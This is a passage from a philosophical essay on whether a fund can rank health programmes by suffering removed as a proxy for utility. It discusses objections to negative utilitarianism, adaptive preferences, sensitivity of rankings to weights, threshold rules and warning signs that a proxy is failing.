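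Some defenders of suffering-focused views give practical replies. David Pearce argues that nobody could plan or carry out such an act without causing distress. John Watkins pointed out that life might evolve again, perhaps with worse results. R. N. Smart's brother, J. J. C. Smart, answered that a thorough enough explosion would at least keep the Earth free of pain for hundreds of millions of years. Pearce and Watkins give good reasons not to attempt the destruction, but if it happened painlessly and life never returned, the result would still rank first for least suffering.

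Others say that a ruler is not always permitted to do what would have the best result. Clark Wolf suggests combining a concern for suffering with rights, so that policymakers have no right to decide whether other people's lives are worth living. A ruler may also have reason to cooperate with people who have different values, nearly all of whom would oppose the plan. These replies restrict what the ruler may do, but someone who accepts them can still rank the empty world first. She would then need something besides the ranking to decide how to act.

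Vinding, in *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics*, goes further and denies that an absence of conscious life is bad at all. When he was a classical utilitarian, he thought such an absence was tragic, mainly because he wanted to be consistent. He reasoned that if death is bad because it reduces the amount of happy life, then failing to create a happy person must be bad for the same reason. He now thinks that death is bad because of the suffering and frustrated preferences it involves, and someone who never exists has neither. He adds that consciousness stops every night when we sleep, and we rarely consider that bad.

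The comparison with sleep isn't very convincing, because people go to sleep expecting to wake up. Vinding can answer that they want to wake up, and that killing them would frustrate this preference. But in Smart's case death is instant and painless, so Vinding can count only the frustrated preferences against it. He therefore has a reason to reject ranking outcomes by felt suffering alone. The philosophers Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist doubt that frustrated preferences are a strong enough objection. They argue that once everyone is dead, it is unclear whose preferences are frustrated, and that if the world continued, far more preferences would probably be frustrated over time. Defenders reply that the past preferences of the dead still count.

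Part of the dispute is about how good people's lives are. Vinding cites a pilot study by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who had students' phones vibrate at random times and asked whether they would relive the experience they had just had. On average they said no 72 percent of the time. If most moments have little value, less is lost if the world is empty than people imagine. Metzinger admits that the study was too small to be significant. The question is also a poor test of whether a moment was worse than nothing, since someone who wouldn't choose to relive ten minutes at a bus stop may still be glad to have been alive for them.

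Knutsson argues that classical utilitarians have a similar problem. Classical utilitarianism implies that it would be right to kill everyone and replace them with a larger population if total happiness minus suffering would be higher, even if the new population suffered more. This is a fair reply to classical utilitarians who think Smart's case refutes only their opponents, but it doesn't make suffering a better proxy for the utility of people who value anything else.

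Smart's case shows that suffering is a bad proxy only if the person using it wants to measure something else. If the fund's staff value knowledge, friendship and enjoyment, and use suffering to estimate how much of them an outcome contains, then the case shows that their proxy fails, because they would rank the empty world last or close to last if they considered it directly. Someone who believes that u = −S isn't using suffering as a proxy. She may accept that the empty world is best, in which case she and the staff disagree about value. Or she may find that she can't accept this, and learn that −S was never her utility function.

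The same distinction applies to Cleo's sedation, with less at stake. Suppose utility is engagement minus k times suffering. Cleo's utility is then 8 − 6k without sedation and 1 − k with it, so sedation makes her better off if k is greater than 1.4. A relative who gives suffering twice the weight of engagement could know every fact about Cleo's condition and still approve of the sedation. But another relative might weight the two equally and approve only because her pain score will fall. He would be making a mistake, and he would recognise it if someone described the rest of her day.

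### People who have learned to expect little

Ranking options by suffering can also favour those that leave people deprived, because people often adapt to deprivation and suffer less from it. Amartya Sen has long objected to judging how well people are doing by their pleasures and desires, since someone who has been poor or oppressed all her life may learn to want little and take pleasure in small things. Many patients adapt to illness in a similar way, but Sen's point is the moral one that unjust treatment is no less unjust when the person has stopped minding it.

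Using suffering to choose between options makes the problem worse. Suppose girls in a village have never been to school and don't expect to go, and their average suffering is 2 out of 10. A fund could pay for two years of schooling, after which most of them would have to leave, and their average suffering would rise to 3 because they would know what they were missing. Or it could pay for a radio series that praised traditional roles and lowered their average suffering to 1. Ranked by suffering, the radio series comes first, doing nothing second and schooling last. A fund that followed this ranking would make the girls' deprivation easier to bear instead of reducing it.

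A hedonist can defend part of this ranking. If the girls really feel better after the radio series, and nothing else about their experience gets worse, it has done them some good. She can also object that the comparison ignored the pleasure of learning and covered only a year, since girls who can read may later avoid illness, debt and violent marriages. She can correct both faults without giving up hedonism, by counting pleasure as well as suffering and measuring both over the girls' lifetimes.

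Outsiders can also err in the other direction, by assuming that someone who is content in circumstances they would hate has been fooled. People who become disabled sometimes find new activities and friendships that they value as much as the old ones, and it would be insulting to tell them that their satisfaction doesn't count. It helps to ask people who have lived both ways, and to ask whether someone became content by finding other good things or by giving up hope of getting any.

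If the girls tell an interviewer they trust that they are lonely and frightened, the original survey measured their suffering badly. If those who go to school are glad they went, despite the disappointment, suffering was a poor proxy for what they prefer. But some girls might be content either way and have no preference even after trying both. A list theorist would still say that the ones who can't read are missing something important, a strict hedonist would disagree, and more information about the girls' feelings wouldn't settle their disagreement.

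## Making decisions when the link is in doubt

The fund's staff can't confirm that the programme that removes the most suffering also has the highest utility, but they still have to choose a programme. Their doubts matter only if resolving them could change that choice, and the staff can use the scores they already have to check whether it could.

### How much depends on the weight

Let w be the weight on suffering, and let abilities and years of life each have weight (1 − w)/2. The pain clinic scored 9, 3 and 1 on the three features, so its total is 9w + 4(1 − w)/2, or 2 + 7w. Vaccination's total is 5.5 − 1.5w and cataract surgery's is 5 − 2w.

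| Weight on suffering | Pain clinic | Vaccination | Cataract surgery | Loss from choosing by suffering alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| 0.2 | 3.4 | 5.2 | 4.6 | 1.8 |
| 0.4 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 4.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 6.2 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 0 |
| 1 | 9.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 0 |

The clinic is the better choice only when w is above about 0.41. Trustees who disagree about whether w is 0.1 or 0.3 can therefore choose vaccination without settling the matter, but they would have to settle it if they disagreed about whether w is 0.3 or 0.5. If the right weight is 0.2, a fund that chooses the clinic because it removes the most suffering gets 3.4 points instead of 5.2.

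Decision analysts often check whether changing the weights would change which option ranks first. *Using simulation to incorporate dynamic criteria into multiple criteria decision-making* (2020) compares options that affect costs, jobs and queues. One option stays best unless the weight on cost exceeds the combined weights on local jobs, customer satisfaction and two measures of queuing. People can discuss whether cost matters that much without agreeing on exact weights. In an example from *Detecting and approximating decision boundaries in low dimensional spaces* (2023), hybrid cars rank first, but small changes in the weights may put combustion engines ahead.

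The scores are uncertain too. In 10,000 trials, the simulation study also changed its scores at random by up to 10 percent. If the fund's staff did the same with w at 0.4, vaccination would come first in about 63 percent of trials and the clinic in nearly all the others. With w at 0.2, errors of that size could never put the clinic first.

The staff can use the same totals to decide how much to pay for research on the weight, such as more interviews with patients. Research is worth paying for only if it might change which programme they choose. Suppose they think two values of w are equally likely, and they would learn from the research which one is right.

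| Possible weights | Expected total without research | Expected total with research | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or 0.3 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 0 |
| 0.35 or 0.45 | 4.9 | 5.06 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 or 0.6 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 0.8 |

In the first row, vaccination is better at both weights, so the research is worth nothing. In the last row, the staff would switch to the clinic if w turned out to be 0.6. If vaccination's 4.9 points cost £1 million, a gain of 0.8 points is worth about £163,000, which is the most the staff should pay for the research. A real survey would be worth less because it would leave some doubt, especially as the weight is partly a value judgment.

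These figures assume that a point is worth the same whichever weight is right. The staff could instead fix the value of a point of life-years at 1 and let the value of a point of suffering vary. A w of 0.2 makes a point of suffering worth 0.5, and a w of 0.6 makes it worth 3. The average is 1.75, which is above the 1.4 at which the clinic and vaccination tie. So with the same beliefs about w, the staff would choose vaccination by the first method and the clinic by the second. They need to decide which unit to hold fixed before they average.

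Instead of averaging, they could use robust optimisation, which protects against the worst result over a set of plausible weights. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026), a paper on running healthcare services, describes this approach. If w could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, vaccination's total is never below 4.3 and the clinic's can be as low as 3.4, so a cautious fund chooses vaccination. But if caution means limiting how much the fund could lose by making the wrong choice, the clinic is better. It would fall short of the better option by at most 1.8 points, while vaccination could fall short by 3.3. Both rules also depend on the range of weights the staff consider plausible.

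### Five ways to rely less on suffering

If the choice does depend on an uncertain link, the staff have at least five ways to use suffering more cautiously as a stand-in for utility, and they can combine them.

Decision-makers can add features to the score. This is the most direct way to catch losses such as when a sedated patient suffers less but can no longer talk to her family. But each new feature needs a measure and a weight, and may count a benefit the score already includes. *DCZNMaker* (2024), which describes a web tool for comparing options on several features, warns that people find it harder to stay consistent as features and options multiply. Staying consistent is harder still when the features interact. *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs* (2021) scores responses to invasive crayfish on four features and adds up the weighted scores, because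 a more general formula would require people to supply many more numbers.

Adding a feature can change the choice only if its weight times the difference between the options on that feature exceeds the gap between their totals. If the staff add dignity with a weight of 0.05, and two programmes differ on it by 4 points, the gap changes by about 0.2. That could change the choice between vaccination and the clinic when w is 0.4, but not when w is 0.2.

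The fund's staff can use suffering to rank only options similar to those on which they tested its link to utility. If they have followed patients taking various painkillers and found that the ones in less pain were better off, they can use pain ratings to choose between clinics that prescribe those drugs. They can't use the result for a clinic that relies on sedatives, even if its patients have the same illnesses. This is probably the safest use of suffering as a proxy, but it doesn't help the fund choose between vaccination and a pain clinic, its main decision, because the two have little in common. It also discourages the fund from trying new treatments, unless the staff pay for a test first.

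Decision-makers can set a limit on suffering and rank the options within it by other features, so they don't have to say how much suffering is worth a year of life. A limit would suit a fund that wanted nobody to be in agony and cared more about other things once that was achieved. In *The Value and Significance of Ill-Being*, Woodard describes related moral views, called sufficiency views, on which our reasons to benefit someone change once she has enough.

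But the choice of limit can determine which programme wins. Suppose the staff require a programme to score at least 4 for suffering removed. The clinic and vaccination both qualify, and vaccination wins by 11 points to 4 on the other two features. If they require a score of 5, only the clinic qualifies. The staff have avoided choosing a weight, but they have to choose a limit instead, which is no easier to defend. *Against Negative Utilitarianism* gives the example of scalding water, which can cool gradually until it is only a slight inconvenience. No particular degree seems to make all the difference. The staff can reduce the problem by fully comparing options near the limit instead of rejecting them automatically.

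The staff can use suffering to rule out only the worst options. The proxy can be much less accurate for this than for choosing the best option. If suffering removed and utility follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.5, an option in the top tenth for suffering removed has about a one in three chance of being in the top tenth for utility. An option in the bottom tenth for suffering removed has less than a 1 percent chance of being in the top tenth for utility, so the staff would rarely reject an excellent programme. They would still have to compare the remaining 90 percent in some other way.

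The staff should also avoid ruling out a programme just because it relieves little suffering. A programme that prevents sudden deaths removes almost no suffering, but may be one of the best they could fund. It makes more sense to reject options that cause severe suffering or leave people in it. Heavy sedation would pass this test, so the staff need other features to rule it out.

Finally, the staff can revise the features as results come in. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about incomplete scores supports this when the steps are small, and revising lets the staff correct mistakes they couldn't have predicted. They can also revise the weights, for instance by asking the trustees to compare invented programmes. A trustee who prefers scores of 3, 5 and 5 to scores of 6, 2 and 2 must give suffering a weight below 0.5. If she also prefers 8, 2 and 2 to 1, 5 and 5, her weight must be above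 0.3. The clinic and vaccination tie at a weight between these limits, so she needs to answer at least one more question to rank them.

Revising the score comes too late for anyone the first version has already harmed. It also lets staff change the features whenever a favourite programme does badly. They can guard against this by writing down in advance which findings would make them change the score, and by publishing results under the old score as well as the new one.

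### Whether suffering is a better guide to bad outcomes than to good ones

Using suffering to rule out options makes most sense if it is a better guide to utility at the bottom of the scale than at the top. We might expect this because a good life may need many things at once. Suppose it requires freedom from severe suffering, friendship, liberty, good health and worthwhile work. If people who don't suffer severely have each of the other four with a probability of 0.8, independently of the rest, only 41 percent of them have good lives, and nobody who suffers severely does. Learning that someone suffers severely therefore tells us more about whether her life is good than learning that she doesn't.

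So far this shows only that a life of severe suffering isn't good. To show that it is bad, one has to add that suffering alone can make a life bad. The philosopher Thomas Hurka has defended the view that a world containing only intense, mindless pleasure may be good but is surely not very good, whereas a world containing only intense physical pain is very bad.

A 2024 forum post, *Complexity of value but not disvalue implies more focus on s-risk*, uses the same contrast to suggest that the worst futures could be much worse than the best ones are good. (An s-risk is a risk of suffering on a cosmic scale.) Many people think the most valuable things are a complicated mixture of meaning, friendship, love and beauty, yet think extreme pain is both simple and extremely bad. The post suggests that complex goods plausibly take much more energy to produce than suffering does. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's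 guide to reducing s-risks* argues that a utopia would require many desirable conditions together, while a massive increase in suffering is a relatively simple condition and so may be easier to prevent.

One reader of the post thought that joy, satisfaction and optimism last much longer than simple pleasures and pains, so these complex goods might add up to more than they do. Another replied that anyone who thinks this has probably never suffered badly enough to know, just as someone who has smelled only mildly unpleasant things can't judge how long she could stay in a room full of decaying animals. The first reader thought he would probably agree to spend one year in the worst hell imaginable if he could then spend one in the best imaginable heaven, though he didn't trust such guesses. The second wouldn't accept it even for a thousand years of heaven.

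Another reader cited a survey in which about 10 percent of respondents preferred a gamble between heaven and hell, with a less than even chance of heaven, to certain oblivion. Those people apparently think heaven is better than hell is bad, a view the post called extremely rare. However, 6 percent of the sample preferred certain hell to not existing, so some respondents may have answered carelessly or valued existence for its own sake. One reader also argued that few people kill themselves, although everyone can choose whether to go on living. The usual reply is that evolution gave people a strong drive to survive whatever their lives are like. The suicide rate is also weak evidence about severe suffering because most people aren't suffering severely.

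Carl Shulman had challenged the idea that suffering takes fewer resources to produce than pleasure in a 2012 blog post, arguing that equipment designed for the purpose could produce both equally efficiently. Knutsson (2017) replies by raising his doubt about units, and compares Shulman's question to asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient. This is a good objection to Shulman, but it applies equally to the forum post, which makes the same kind of comparison.

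The fund can leave that dispute aside because its staff only need severe suffering to be a reliable sign of a bad outcome. They aren't comparing the best and worst possible futures. There is some evidence that the bottom of the scale is more predictable than the top. *Minimising misery* (Lelkes 2013) reports that people's observable characteristics correlate more strongly with unhappiness than with happiness. Lelkes's journal article of the same name used data on about 57,000 people in 29 European countries. It found that unhappiness varied much more between social groups than high levels of happiness did, whether measured by life satisfaction or self-reported happiness. This fits the idea that happiness depends on many things that surveys miss. The evidence is indirect, though, because Lelkes was predicting unhappiness from people's circumstances, not utility from suffering.

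Suffering is most reliable as a sign of a bad outcome when it is severe and takes up much of many people's lives. Woodard imagines a woman, Laila, who breaks her arm on a Tuesday. The pain makes her life worse, but her life may still be going well, even on that Tuesday. The people with cluster headaches who reported middling life satisfaction are a harder case, because their attacks are agonising but brief. An hour of agony isn't enough to show that someone's life is bad, nor is one person's agony enough to show that an outcome involving thousands of people is bad.

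Even then, the staff have to look for more than one kind of suffering. If pain, terror, grief and loneliness can each ruin a life, a fund that measures only pain will miss many ruined lives. Some bad outcomes, such as an epidemic that kills children quickly, also involve little suffering. The staff can therefore treat a high suffering score as good evidence that an outcome is bad, but a low score is weak evidence that it isn't.

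People who think that nothing is better than being free of suffering would reject the contrast between the top and bottom of the scale. They think a life without suffering is already at the top, so they have no reason to trust suffering less as a stand-in for utility there. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* mentions Epicurean views of this kind, on which the complete absence of pain is the limit of pleasure.

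### What people with different values can agree on

The trustees may disagree about what makes a life good, but they almost certainly all think suffering is bad. *Pain and Value* (Swenson 2006) begins, "If anything is intrinsically bad, pain is," and Swenson thinks even a sceptic should accept this. Woodard quotes R. N. Smart making a similar point about policy, that people agree more readily on evils than on goods. He also quotes Smart's brother, J. J. C. Smart, who added that Bentham and Mill might disagree about whether poetry is better than pushpin, a simple game, but would both choose an occasional visit to the dentist over chronic toothache.

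DiGiovanni uses this agreement to argue for reducing severe suffering when one is uncertain about ethics. Under several approaches to moral uncertainty, a person should sometimes choose an action that many plausible views support, even if it isn't the best action according to the view she finds most likely. In a footnote, the forum post similarly suggests that people who value only happiness and people who also value justice and diversity could focus on reducing suffering, at least when the most efficient way to increase happiness would reduce justice or diversity.

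Woodard points out that the Smarts cite no evidence that people agree more on evils. Psychologists have found that people predict fairly well whether they will react positively or negatively to something, but are much worse at predicting how strong either kind of reaction will be and how long it will last. There is also some evidence that people are often less aware of their negative feelings than of their positive ones. One reader of the forum post objected that in Christian theology people can't reach the most desirable states without suffering. But a Christian who believes this can still think suffering is bad in itself and worth enduring, as a patient might think about an operation.

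The agreement is therefore probably widespread, but the fund can't choose a programme on that basis alone. If all the trustees think suffering is bad, they all give it a weight above zero. They can then rank one programme above another if it removes more suffering and does at least as well on every other feature. None of the fund's three programmes beats another in this way.

Suppose three trustees weight suffering at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, and each split the remaining weight equally between abilities and years of life. If they vote, vaccination beats the clinic two to one. If they average their weights, suffering gets about 0.47, and the clinic wins. They all agree that suffering is bad, but they can't choose between the two options without also agreeing on how to combine their weights.

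Nearly everyone thinks it is bad for someone to suffer, for a child to die of measles, or for someone to go blind. The fund has to compare suffering with death and blindness, and people disagree about how bad death and blindness are. J. J. C. Smart's toothache example doesn't help with this comparison, because he weighs the toothache only against other suffering.

Even one person can find it hard to weigh pleasure against pain. Woodard imagined half an hour in a warm bath and half an hour of being cold, with the pleasure and the pain equally intense, and asked himself whether adding both would make his life better or worse. He couldn't answer confidently, and suspected, much as Knutsson would, that his values had already influenced his judgment of how much pleasure and pain there was.

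A trustee might want to give suffering extra weight to be safe. Woodard discusses an objection from Toby Ord, who imagines someone watching the end of a film while very hungry. Suppose the film gives her 3 units of good and her hunger takes away 2. Staying is then better for her by 1 unit. But if suffering counts double morally, the value of staying is 3 − 4 = −1, so staying makes the outcome worse even though it is better for the only person affected. Woodard considers this objection powerful but not decisive, since some other ethical principles that people accept have the same consequence. The objection gives the trustees a reason not to choose a high weight merely because everyone agrees that suffering is bad.

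DiGiovanni describes an argument that uncertainty about ethics can also favour reducing the risk of human extinction, so that people survive to work out what matters. The reply is that people could also lose control of the future in ways that lead to vast suffering, and then survival alone wouldn't preserve their options. The argument for survival could support vaccination in a small way, because children who survive measles can later decide for themselves what makes their lives good.

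Agreement that suffering is bad helps the staff more in designing a programme than in choosing between programmes. If a cheap numbing cream makes injections hurt less and has no other effect, every trustee can support adding it to the vaccination programme, whatever weight they give to suffering.

### Signs that a proxy is failing

Once a programme is running, the staff should look again at whether to rank by suffering if they notice any of these:

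- Suffering scores keep improving, but deaths, complaints or patients' answers about the rest of their lives get worse or stay the same.
- Most of the improvement comes from a method that wasn't used when the staff tested the link, such as a new sedative.
- Ratings pile up just below a cutoff. If a day counts as severe at 7 out of 10, a sudden increase in 6s is suspicious.
- Clinics report much larger improvements than independent interviewers find among the same patients.
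- People who understand what the top-ranked programme would do for them keep refusing it.
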